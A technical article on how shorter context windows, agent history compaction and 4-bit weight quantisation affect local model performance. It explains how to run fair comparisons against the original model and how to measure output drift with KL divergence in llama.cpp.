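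Coding agents, which are programs that let a model read files, edit them and run commands in a loop, mostly handle a full window by compacting the session, which means replacing its older part with a summary. *AutoCompact* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code do this automatically as the session nears the limit. Most agents wait until the session has filled 90 to 95% of the window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). That leaves 50,000 to 100,000 tokens free in a window of a million, but only about 3,000 to 6,000 in one of 64k. Qwen3.8 27B spends about 8,000 tokens reasoning about a hard question, so on a 24 GB card it could run out of room before the agent compacts anything.

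### How reasoning uses up the window

Users who run out of memory with Qwen3.6 27B can shorten the context window, but Qwen advises keeping at least 128K tokens "to preserve thinking capabilities". Qwen gives no test scores to support this, but the output lengths it recommends for the model help explain it. These are 32,768 tokens for most questions and 81,920 for hard mathematics and programming problems. A 64k window cannot hold the longer output, and the shorter one would fill Ollama's entire default window for a 24 GB card, leaving no room for the question.

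Reasoning also accumulates over a session. By default, Qwen3.6 keeps only the reasoning it has written since the user's latest message. That saves a lot of space in an ordinary chat, but a coding agent may take a hundred steps after a single message, and all the reasoning from those steps stays in the window. An optional setting also keeps the reasoning from earlier messages. Qwen recommends it for agents because the model repeats less of its work and often uses fewer tokens overall. This setting is on by default in Qwen4 35B-A3B. Qwen suggests allowing that model up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning on agent tasks and another 131,072 for the final response, which together are one and a half times the window of Qwen3.8 27B.

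*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (VG and PS, 2026) tested Qwen3.8 27B with a small context window of 49,429 tokens on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. For each task, the model has to write a code change that passes tests it cannot see. Each task ran twice with compaction and twice without.

Without compaction, 102 of the 200 sessions ended because the model's reasoning in a single turn used up the rest of the window. Only 2 ended because the conversation had become too long. The median prompt at the last successful turn was 17,800 tokens, little more than a third of the window. With compaction, 85 of 200 sessions still failed because of reasoning in a single turn, since shortening the history cannot make room for a turn that needs more than the whole window.

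Lowering the reasoning effort would save tokens, but in Migdal's science tests it also lowered the scores. For Qwen4, Unsloth warns that less effort doesn't always save time in long agent tasks, because the model fails and retries more often.

### The same model with different windows

Few experiments change only the context window while keeping the model and tasks the same. Most also change how the harness manages the history, partly because an agent with a short window and no history management often just stops. For each model, the figures below compare the share of coding tasks completed with a longer and a shorter window.

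| Source | Model | Longer context | Shorter context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 71.4% at 8k or more | 51.9% at 2k, old messages dropped |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30.4% at 256k | 28.8% with compaction at 16k |
| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, SWE-PolyBench Verified | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.5% at 256k | 18.6% with compaction at 16k |
| *SWE-MeM* | Qwen3 4B | 7.0% at 128k | 5.2% at 32k |
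| *CliffCompaction* | Kimi K2.6 | 73.87% at full context | 73.27% with compaction at 32k |
| *CliffCompaction* | GLM 5.3 Flash | 73.03% at 200k | 70.97% with compaction at about 45k |

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs for each score and found that cutting the context from 256k to 16k lowered the SWE-bench Verified score by 1.6 points. That is 8 tasks out of 500, a small loss for a sixteenfold cut. *CliffCompaction* (2026) found an even smaller difference for Kimi K2.6 at 32k, though the model did worse at 8k. The 4-billion-weight model in *SWE-MeM* (2026) had a much larger proportional loss, about a quarter of the tasks it could solve, but it solved very few at any context length.

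These results probably overstate how well short windows work on a personal machine. Qwen3-Coder answers without a separate reasoning phase, so it avoids the failure that ended half of VG and PS's sessions. A compaction threshold also differs from a hard limit. If a harness compacts at 32k while the server still allows 256k, the model can reason for another 50,000 tokens when necessary, but a 24 GB card lacks the memory for those tokens.

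VG and PS tested a hard limit of 49k tokens, but only compared compaction with no compaction inside it. On long sessions, where compaction could act, the model solved its task in 42 of 102 sessions without it and 54 of the matching 102 with it, a barely significant difference (p = 0.043). On short sessions the two versions did about equally well, as expected, with 44 and 45 solved out of 98. VG and PS work for the company that makes the compaction software, and the 40 tasks they added to check their first result showed a similar gain that was not significant on its own. They did not run the same tasks with 128k or 256k tokens, so the study can't show how much the 49k window reduced the model's ability.

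*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) ran Qwen3.6 on 169 coding tasks with three context window sizes, from 20,480 to 262,144 tokens. It tested each size with an ordinary harness and with one that showed the model less text per turn. With the ordinary harness, scores were higher in larger windows. The gap between the two harnesses was widest at 20,480 tokens and almost disappeared at 262,144, where fewer than 1% of tasks reached the token limit. This suggests that managing context carefully matters most in a small window. However, the sizes were tested one after another, so software changes may account for part of the trend, and each task had only 480 seconds.

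The harness can matter more than the window. At 32k tokens, Qwen3 solved from 22 to 42 of 199 coding tasks in *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026), depending on how the harness kept the history. Los Techies raised Qwen3-Coder 30B's score on one task from 0 to 100 points by changing one setting in Aider so that the model returned whole files instead of lists of changes. A score from a 32k window in one harness is therefore a poor guide to a 32k window in another. Few experiments vary both the window and the precision of the weights, and the next section sets out a design for doing so.

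### When a shorter context does as well

Models often use long inputs poorly, even when the inputs fit in the window. They are most likely to miss facts in the middle of a long text, where Red Hat's *Context wall* reports that accuracy can fall by 30% or more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes the advertised window from the effective context length, the largest context at which a model still meets a set standard of reliability on a particular kind of work. A model that can find one fact in 128,000 tokens may fail at a much shorter length to make a change that depends on several files. Cutting the window to the effective length loses nothing on that kind of work. A later section covers whether 4-bit weights shorten the effective length further.

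*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, on coding, search and document tasks. One version of the harness kept the whole history, while another compacted it often enough to hold the context to roughly 16k to 50k tokens. The models lost little or no accuracy with compaction. On long software tasks, their performance did not collapse even when the harness allowed only one action between compactions.

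The harness stored long documents as files and gave the model commands to read parts of them, so the model could read a document too long for its context window a section at a time. This requires an agent harness, and doesn't help someone who pastes a report into an ordinary chat interface.

Shorter contexts are also faster and cheaper. On an Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 GB of shared memory, Belcak and colleagues found that several models took about twice as long per token at the longest contexts tested. On rented cards, serving Qwen 3 Coder Next with a 256k window cost seven times as much per generated token as serving it with a 16k window.

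Small models may gain the most from a shorter history. VG and PS also tested an earlier version of their software with 239 questions about recorded agent sessions. A 1.2-billion-weight model answered 17.6% correctly with 32k tokens of history, 24.7% when the program simply cut the history to 16k, and 33.5% with the history compacted to 16k, so it did worse with more to read. A 9-billion-weight model answered 57.7% correctly with its history compacted to 32k and 54.4% with the full 64k, a difference that may be due to chance. Each result comes from a single run.

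Code completion follows a similar pattern at much shorter lengths. In *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the languages engineers use to describe computer chips, fine-tuned small models did best with 2,048 tokens of surrounding code. One model with 6.7 billion weights gave the exact completion for 25.7% of the examples in one language with 2,048 tokens and 19.8% with 4,096. Two large commercial models kept improving on most languages up to 8,192 tokens, the longest setting tested.

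Training can make models better at managing a short context. Qwen3-Coder 30B solved 51.6% of coding tasks with a 256k-token window. After *SWE-MeM* trained it to manage its own history, it solved 60.2% with a 32k-token window. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept the window the same length and trained the same base model to decide when to compact its context, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified by 9.2 points.

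Compaction accounts for only part of that gain. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also ran their trained model with its requests to compact ignored. With a budget of $4 per task, compaction added only 1.9 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the model becoming a better programmer. At $0.10 per task, compaction added 19.9 points, because a shorter history makes each step cheaper and the agent gets further before the budget runs out. People who run models at home are limited by time rather than money, but the same effect should apply to them.

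### What compaction loses

A summary leaves out information that the model may need later. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped each one partway, had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from there. The agent then solved 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best of the 12 summarising models, Claude Opus 5.

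This seems to contradict Belcak and colleagues, but differences between the two tests explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues gave the agent only as many further steps as the original attempt had needed, so an agent that had lost a detail had no spare steps to look it up again. Their coding histories were also short, averaging between about 2,300 and 5,500 tokens when compaction happened, which left summaries of a few hundred tokens. A harness with a 64k window would not compact histories that short and would allow longer summaries. Some of the loss would also have occurred without compaction, since an agent that has solved a task three times can fail on the fourth.

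The effect of compaction depends on the kind of work, which matters when choosing a window. In web research, the agent solved 52.9% of tasks when compaction came a quarter of the way through, but only 34.6% when it came at three quarters. In coding, the rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. A coding agent's progress is mostly in the files it has edited, which survive compaction. Even with no history or summary, the agent finished 71.9% of the coding tasks from the three-quarter point. A research agent's findings exist only in its context unless it writes them to a file.

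Keeping the old text in a file only partly helps. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models archive parts of their history and found that they reopened the archived material after 3.5% to 18.6% of compactions, depending on the model. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saving the history to a file kept two models with million-token windows close to their normal scores on a test of reproducing research papers, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

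Compaction also takes time. In VG and PS's study, writing a summary took a median of 161 seconds on Nvidia H100 cards, which are far faster than home hardware. When they limited sessions to 60 turns or 45 minutes, compaction no longer helped, and the model solved its task in 59 of 120 sessions with it against 63 of 120 without. Compaction may also never happen if its threshold is too high. With a window of 56,320 tokens, a threshold of 24k led to compaction in 20 of 50 sessions, but a threshold of 48k did so in only 4, because most sessions had already run out of room. A harness set to compact at 90% of the window would have started later still. The differences in scores between thresholds were too small to be conclusive.

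For some tasks, no compaction threshold helps. The documentation for alexandreaxell's *context compactor*, an LM Studio add-on that compacts conversations, describes what can happen when a task requires repeatedly consulting a large body of data, such as 3 MB of program code translated back from machine instructions. The summary drops details the model still needs, so the model rereads the data, which fills the window and triggers another compaction, and the chat makes no progress. The documentation recommends turning the add-on off for such work and giving the model a tool that returns one function at a time.

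## Setting up a fair test against the original model

To measure how much capability a model loses from 4-bit weights or a shorter context window, a tester compares two runs that differ only in that change. In practice, other settings usually differ too, because the original tends to run on a server and the reduced copy on a desktop, with different defaults. An early test of 4-bit weights had this problem.

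In November 2024, Paul Gauthier, who develops Aider, ran several copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B through Aider's code editing test. Willison (2024), in *Quantization matters*, relayed his first results, which were 71.4% for both the original BF16 weights and Ollama's 16-bit copy, and 53.4% for Ollama's Q4_K_M file. Gauthier then revised his article about the test as readers sent corrections. The final version lists 66.9% for Ollama's Q4_K_M file and 72.2% for another 4-bit copy.

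About three quarters of the original 18-point drop therefore disappeared. Gauthier's notes list two faults in the earlier work: the first version included the wrong Ollama models, and the earlier Ollama runs used the default window of 2,048 tokens. He does not say how much of the 13.5-point rise came from fixing each. The short window alone could explain the whole rise, since it lowered the 16-bit copy's score by 19.5 points, but the wrong models may account for some of it. The remaining gap between Ollama's 4-bit and 16-bit copies is 4.5 points, based on single runs.

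A tester can avoid most of these problems by first saving the exact 4-bit file, running the original model at BF16 in the same program, and reproducing the score its developer published. The tester can then swap in the 4-bit file or shorten the context window, making one change at a time.

### Keep the exact file

Migdał tested Unsloth's files of Qwen3.8 27B, but Unsloth replaced them on 19 August 2026, a week before he published. The files behind most of his results are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those tests exactly. Unsloth (2026) reports that its new method improved the small files a great deal and the larger ones much less, and that it still uses the old method for the larger ones. Migdał's 4-bit result may therefore hold for the current file too, but only new tests would show whether it does.

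Unsloth updated the files again in November. A user pointed out in the discussions on Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF* that a 3-bit file was still the old one, so for a time the download page offered both old and new files. The page's history may not help tell them apart either. Unsloth merged the earlier changes to another version of the model, *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, into a single entry.

The label inside a file can also be wrong. A user's report on Hugging Face (2026) lists several mixed-precision files labelled with the wrong type, including an 8-bit file marked Q4_K_M. The file sizes showed that only the labels were wrong. A tester who copied the type from the program's display would have reported the 8-bit file's results as 4-bit results.

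The remedy is to save a copy of the file and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if any byte changes. Remaking the file from the same recipe is not a substitute. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8-27B EXL3 K5/K6* (2026), which covers a different quantised copy, warns that a rebuild can produce different bytes and tells users to check downloads against the published hashes.

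### Run the original in the same program

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the program used to run a model can change its score. They ran five models at 16 bits in five programs and compared the results with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the prompts, the hardware and the rule for picking tokens the same. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 7-billion-weight reasoning model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen scored 78.47% in transformers, 78.24% in llama.cpp and 61.87% in Ollama.

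The testers traced most of Ollama's shortfall to two defaults. The first was a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. This interferes with step-by-step working, which has to repeat numbers and phrases, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. The second was an extra start marker that Ollama put in front of the prompt, even when told to leave the prompt alone. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. Someone who compared the original model in transformers with a 4-bit file in Ollama would have wrongly attributed both losses to the 4-bit weights.

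Other differences remain after a tester has corrected the defaults, because programs group and round their sums differently. Neither of Ollama's two defaults changed the overall scores of Qwen3 4B, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, still ranged from 34.81% in vLLM to 38.89% in llama.cpp. A tester who ran the original in vLLM and a 4-bit file in llama.cpp would give the 4-bit file a 4-point advantage. llama.cpp can also score lower than vLLM. A model card on FriendliAI for a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8 27B lists a score of 0.563 for the BF16 original in vLLM and 0.494 in llama.cpp, and warns readers not to compare scores across the two.

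Pape and colleagues found that the best-scoring program changed from model to model, so no program is the correct one. For testing a Q4_K_M file on a home machine, the natural choice is to run both models in llama.cpp, with the original converted to llama.cpp's file format at 16 bits.

### Reproduce the published score

Once the original is running, the next step is to reproduce the score its developer published. If the scores match, the template, sampling settings, output limit and scoring are probably all close to the developer's. Migdał did this first. His BF16 runs matched Qwen's figures on GPQA Diamond at the first attempt, and also on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out at the command line. That gave him good reason to attribute the 2-bit file's lower scores to the file rather than to his setup.

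Unsloth had much more trouble with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Llama 3.1 8B should score about 68%, but faulty implementations of the test gave it 35%. Unsloth blames several subtle errors, one of which involves how answers are tokenized. Llama's vocabulary has one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space in front, so a scorer that counts only one of them misses some of that answer's probability. Counting both raised the score only from 67.8% to 68.2%, so other errors must have caused most of the gap. Unsloth ended up writing its own version of the test and checking it against the reported scores of several models.

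*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) ran MMLU on Qwen3-14B in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth wrapped the question in the chat template and then read off the probability of each answer letter at the first position of the reply. It gave 21.1%, which is no better than guessing, because the letter did not reliably come first. The same method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral 7B's by only 1.6, so a tester cannot correct for the error by adding a fixed number.

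Using the same faulty scorer for both versions of a model does not make the comparison fair. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so if a scorer reports 35% for a model whose correct score is 68%, it shows only 10 of the model's 43 points above chance. If the scorer shrinks every difference in the same proportion, a real loss of 4 points from 4-bit weights would appear as less than 1 point, and the tester would conclude that the 4-bit version was as good as the original.

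When the scores don't match, the developer's method is worth checking. OpenAI's scripts for its gpt-oss models, described in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), run each GPQA question 8 times and each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, 16 times. The version of the test also matters. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and corrected them in version 2.1, which raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents. Scores from a 2.1 run therefore can't be compared directly with published 2.0 scores.

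### Change one thing and hold the rest equal

Published comparisons often change two things at once. Aider (2025) lists Qwen3 235B at 65.3% on 225 coding exercises when run at BF16 in vLLM, and at 59.1% as a Q5_K_M file in llama.cpp. The 6-point drop may not come entirely from the 5-bit weights, because the program changed too. Even with BF16 and vLLM unchanged, asking the model for a list of edits instead of whole files lowered the score by 4 points.

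Both runs should use the same version of the program. Support for a new model often has bugs at first, which the developers fix over the following weeks. Migdał had to use a llama.cpp build from 16 August because earlier ones did not work with Qwen3.8 27B. According to Unsloth, after the developers fixed an error in how vLLM handled Llama 4, the model's score on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 68.58% to 71.53%. If the baseline were run before such a fix and the 4-bit file after it, the 4-bit file would look better than it is.

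Each run also needs the chat template the model was trained on. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on its own conversation format, and Kundel warns that prompts in any other format at least make the model worse at calling tools. The server also needs the right setting to read the model's tool calls. Qwen3.8 writes its calls in XML, and vLLM reports no calls if the user starts it without the matching option. According to the FriendliAI model card, this missing option can be mistaken for damage from quantization.

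Testers usually use the developer's recommended sampling settings in both runs, and specify every setting so that no program applies its own defaults. Many prefer to have the model always pick the most probable token, which removes one source of chance, but Pape and colleagues note that this can make some reasoning models repeat themselves. Unsloth advises users of its 1-bit files to set a presence penalty, which discourages tokens that have already appeared, because these models otherwise tend to loop. If only the 1-bit model gets the penalty, the test measures the combined effect of the penalty and the compression. Running the original with the penalty as well would separate the two effects.

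Reasoning effort affected Migdał's GPQA scores much more than the step from BF16 to 4 bits did. Qwen3.8 27B defaults to the highest of the three levels he tried. If a program ignores the setting or substitutes another level in one of the runs, the difference in reasoning effort would hide any effect of the weights. Aider ran Qwen3 through hosted services with default settings and could only assume that the services had turned reasoning on. A simple check is to compare the number of reasoning tokens per answer, which should be similar in both runs.

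An output limit that is too low counts unfinished answers as wrong. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the GSM8K problems with its separate reasoning phase turned off and changed nothing but the limit:

| Output limit in tokens | Answers cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Raising the limit further, to 4,096 tokens, brought no further gain. With reasoning on and a limit of 256, the model used every token for reasoning and scored 8.4%. Giving both models the same limit can also lower a quantised copy's score more than the original's. On tasks that both solved, Migdał's 2-bit file wrote about a quarter more tokens than BF16, so a limit that just fits the original's answers would cut off some of the copy's. Reporting the share of cut-off answers for each run shows when this happens.

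Under a time limit, a slower copy of a model can score lower because it runs out of time. Los Techies allowed 300 seconds, and three reasoning models used all of it before they had written any code. In Aider's tests of Qwen3 235B, an exercise took 166 seconds on average in vLLM and 635 in llama.cpp, so a five-minute limit would have penalised the llama.cpp copy for being slow. On a home machine, a time limit may favour the 4-bit file, because the larger original spills into ordinary memory and slows down. Migdał allowed three hours per task. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has an eight-hour limit for every task, which frontier models rarely reach.

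When a test lets a model run programs, the score also depends on the computer that runs them. With the same Claude model and harness, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and loosest limits on memory and processor use. Some of the gap came from tasks that crashed when they briefly exceeded their memory limit. At home, the model and the test may share one machine, and a 16-bit original that fills the system memory leaves less for the tasks than the 4-bit version does.

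The key-value cache should have the same precision in every run. If a tester compresses it to make room for the longer window, a difference in results could come from the window, the cache, or both.

The rule for extracting the answer from the model's text belongs on the same list. Verma scored one set of saved GSM8K answers with three plausible rules, such as taking the last number in the text, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. If a quantised copy formats its answers slightly differently, a strict rule would mark correct answers wrong, which would look like lost ability in mathematics. The surest way to catch this error is to read a sample of the answers marked wrong from both versions.

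### Four runs for two cuts

Most home users run 4-bit weights with a short context window, so the test should measure how much each change reduces capability and whether each makes the other's effect worse. That takes four runs, with BF16 and 4-bit weights each tested at a long and a short window. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Long window | Short window | Cost of the short window |
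|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 weights | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4-bit weights | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| Cost of 4-bit weights | 1 | 5 | |

Going from the top left to the bottom right loses 20 points. The 4-bit weights account for 1 point on their own and the short window for 15, which leaves 4 points that appear only when the two cuts are made together:

(70 − 50) − (70 − 69) − (70 − 55) = 4

Statisticians call this an interaction. If it is real, the loss from 4-bit weights depends on the window length. Someone with enough memory for the long window loses 1 point by using the 4-bit file, while someone limited to the short window loses 5. Testing the weights only at the long window would give a correct result that misleads the second person. A user who compares a hosted model with the copy on a laptop is roughly comparing the original weights and long window with the 4-bit weights and short window. That comparison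 shows the 20-point difference but not how much of it comes from each change.

Such an interaction is plausible for two reasons. If the 4-bit copy writes more tokens to reach the same answer, it fills a short window sooner. A coding agent also summarises its history more often in a short window, and the 4-bit copy has to work from summaries it wrote itself.

For the reasons in the previous section, the program that runs the model has to enforce the short window, and having the harness compact the history at that length is not enough. All four runs should use the same harness and compaction rule. The BF16 run of Qwen3.8 27B with the full window needs about 73 GB for the weights and cache, so it requires a rented 80 GB card.

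Four single runs are not enough to establish the result in the table. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. The interaction combines four scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard deviation is twice that of one run, or more than 3 points here. A 4-point interaction could easily be due to chance, and the 1-point effect of the weights even more easily.

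### When there is no original to run

Some original models are too large to fit on the tester's graphics card. For example, if 22 GB of Qwen3.8 27B's BF16 weights were on the card and the other 33 GB in ordinary desktop memory, the model would produce fewer than two tokens a second. At 8,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond would take about eleven days. Renting a larger card for the baseline is usually better, and the 4-bit file can run on the same card.

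If running the original model is impractical, an 8-bit file in the same program is a reasonable substitute. Unsloth measured Google's Gemma 3 27B at 71.60% on MMLU with an 8-bit file and 71.5% with 16-bit (BF16) weights. The comparison then covers only the step from 8 bits to 4, and the tester should say so.

Even this is out of reach for the largest models. Unsloth lists the biggest Qwen3.8 model at 4.9 TB in full precision and 397 GB in its smallest 1-bit file. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about images, ran most open-weight models locally on four to eight Nvidia A100s each, but used a hosted copy of Kimi K2.5 because of its size.

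A hosted copy is an unreliable baseline because the tester cannot see its precision, template or serving software. Three hosted services listed with BF16 copies of Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B scored 69.2%, 71.4% and 72.2% when Gauthier called them directly, and one service's copy of DeepSeek V2.5, another strong model, scored 0.5%. ndurner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* cites a measurement that put Amazon's hosted copy of gpt-oss-120b 6.3 points below the leading services on GPQA, though its scores later rose. Anyone who has to rely on a hosted baseline should run it more than once, on different days, and record the provider and the date. It also helps to check the local set-up on a smaller model from the same family whose original fits on the tester's hardware and whose published score the tester can reproduce.

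Other models have no 16-bit original. OpenAI published the main weights of gpt-oss only in the 4-bit MXFP4 format, after a final stage of training in that format, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss* notes that all of the model's published scores come from those 4-bit weights. Copying them into a 16-bit file would produce a larger file with the same rounded values, so the baseline is the official 4-bit file, as with Kimi K2.6. Any loss in a Q4_K_M file made from it comes from the second rounding and doesn't measure how much capability models lose with 4-bit weights in general.

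With no 16-bit run to compare against, checking the set-up matters more. Willison (2025) noted that gpt-oss scores differed between hosting services and called for a standard set of test cases that any service could run. OpenAI provides a script close to this, which sends the model a series of requests that need tools. Kundel expects a correct set-up to produce no invalid requests and pass more than 90% of the cases. Since this is only a quick check, Kundel also advises running the full benchmarks and comparing the results with OpenAI's.

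Google's Gemma 3 has two possible baselines, the ordinary BF16 weights and an official 4-bit version that Google trained with the rounding built in. On Unsloth's MMLU test, the 12-billion-weight model scored 67.07% in the official 4-bit version and 67.15% in BF16, and the 27-billion-weight model scored 70.64% in the 4-bit version and 71.5% in BF16. Anyone testing a third party's 4-bit file of Gemma 3 has to find out which of the two it was made from, because a file made from the rounding-trained weights should be compared with Google's 4-bit release.

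## Measuring how far the quantised model's outputs drift

Once the original model and the 4-bit file run in the same program, a tester can give both the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. This requires no task and takes one pass through the text per file. Benchmarks take far longer. Benjamin Marie spent 10 to 20 hours per file on Nvidia H200 cards running 750 questions for *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, published in his newsletter, The Kaitchup.

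Comparing the two models on a few hundred thousand tokens gives a very precise measure of how far the quantised model's outputs have drifted from the original's, but the outputs can change without getting worse.

### The measures, worked on one token

Perplexity comes from the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives the i-th token. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7, which is about what Qwen3.8 27B gets on Wikipedia articles.

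KL divergence ignores which token came next and compares the two models' whole lists of probabilities. At one position, with p for the original and q for the copy, it is:

KL = Σ p(k) × ln(p(k) / q(k))

The sum runs over every token k in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens have any probability:

| Token | Original | 4-bit copy | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.081 |
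| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.000 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.027 |

The KL divergence is 0.027 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Testers usually report the mean over all positions. Some also report the maximum and the 99.9th percentile, which one position in a thousand exceeds.

Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both versions rank the same token first. In the example, both versions rank A first, so the position counts as agreement even though the probabilities changed.

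A figure of 0.027 means that, on text that followed the original's own probabilities, the copy's perplexity would be 2.7% higher than the original's. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, propose another measure, the expected acceptance rate. It takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token and adds these up, which here gives 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90. That is the highest possible chance that the two models pick the same token when each picks at random according to its own probabilities.

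### Running the comparison in llama.cpp

llama.cpp includes a tool for this, which llama.cpp's *Perplexity* documents. The first command saves the original's predictions and the second compares a quantised file with them. The options below follow *llama-perplexity*, another guide to the tool:

```
llama-perplexity -m bf16.gguf -f wiki.test.raw -c 512 --kl-divergence-base bf16.kld
llama-perplexity -m q4_k_m.gguf -f wiki.test.raw -c 512 --kl-divergence-base bf16.kld --kl-divergence
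```

The tester runs the second command once for each quantised model, always with the same text and window length. The saved file is large because it holds a number for every token in the vocabulary at every scored position. For Llama 3, it takes 37 GiB with the usual test text, a set of Wikipedia articles called WikiText-2. Qwen3.8 27B has a vocabulary nearly twice as large, so its file would take around 70 GiB.

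Someone who cannot run the original model can download saved predictions instead. *Qwen3.8-27B Q8_0 Reference Logits for KLD* provides a set, though it comes from an 8-bit file rather than BF16.

llama.cpp's *perplexity* tool scores only the second half of each window, so that every scored token has some text before it. With 512-token windows, each prediction depends on at most 511 earlier tokens, so the test cannot detect damage that appears only in long inputs.

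Compressing the KV cache can cause drift by itself, so the cache precision has to match between the runs. In localbench's *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, which kept the weights at BF16 and compressed only the cache, Gemma 4's outputs drifted noticeably but Qwen 3.6's did not.

Even an unquantised model shows a little drift. llama.cpp's developers compared Llama 3 8B in BF16 with the same weights in FP16, another 16-bit format, and the two versions ranked different tokens first at 0.26% of positions. llama.cpp's comparison tool also rounds the saved predictions, which alone adds a mean KL divergence of about 0.0006, so differences of that size between two files mean little.

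The table shows typical results on Wikipedia text. The Llama figures come from the llama.cpp project. The Qwen figures come from *Qwen3.8-27B-ZipBrain-GGUF* by tooltd, a maker of quantised files, which compared 23 copies of the model in August 2026.

| Model | File | Rise in perplexity | Mean KL divergence | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Q8_0 | 0.04% | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Q6_K | 0.35% | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
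| Llama 3 8B | Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 0.0313 | 91.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Q2_K | 56% | 0.4451 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Q6_K | 0.00% | 0.0023 | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Q4_K_M (Unsloth) | 0.08% | 0.0155 | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Q4_K_M (Intel) | 0.00% | 0.0147 | 94.9% |

Llama 3 8B's outputs drifted about twice as far as Qwen3.8 27B's when both were quantised to Q4_K_M, so the drift measured for one model is a poor guide to another's.

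### Why perplexity can stay level

Intel's file has almost exactly the same perplexity as the BF16 original, 6.9503 against 6.9505, yet it ranks a different token first at one position in twenty. Perplexity barely moves because gains at some positions offset losses at others. In the worked example, the copy does worse than the original when the text continues with A, because its probability for A fell from 0.70 to 0.60, and better when the text continues with B. The gain from one B offsets the loss from about 2.6 As, while the original's probabilities imply 3.5 As for each B. If B is common enough that the text has 2.6 As or fewer for each B, perplexity stays level or improves, even though the predictions have changed throughout.

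*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that, in real models, quantisation looked like symmetric noise on token log-probabilities. Symmetric noise of any size leaves the average log-probability, and so perplexity, unchanged.

*REAL-Q* (2026) adds a reason why chat models are especially prone to it. After chat training, a model's weights are no longer the ones that best predict ordinary text, so rounding them can raise or lower perplexity. The table is consistent with this explanation. If the text followed the original model's own probabilities, the mean KL divergence of the 4-bit Llama file would imply a 3.2% rise in perplexity, and the measured rise was 2.8%. For the 2-bit file, the implied and measured rises are both 56%. These figures appear to come from the base version of Llama 3, which has had no chat training. For Unsloth's Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.8 27B,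 a chat model, the implied rise is 1.6% and the measured rise is 0.08%.

Perplexity is therefore a weak test of a quantised chat model, although a large rise is still a bad sign. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative at any position.

### The worst positions

A mean also doesn't show how unevenly the drift is spread. Unsloth's Q4_K_M file of Qwen3.5 35B had a mean KL divergence of 0.0192, but its 99.9th percentile was 0.5478, nearly thirty times as high. If the original model gives one token nearly all the probability, a divergence of 0.55 means that the quantised model gives that token only about 58%. Over 8,000 tokens of reasoning, about eight positions would have a divergence at least this high, if the model's own text behaved like the test text. Most would do no harm, but one could change a digit or a file name.

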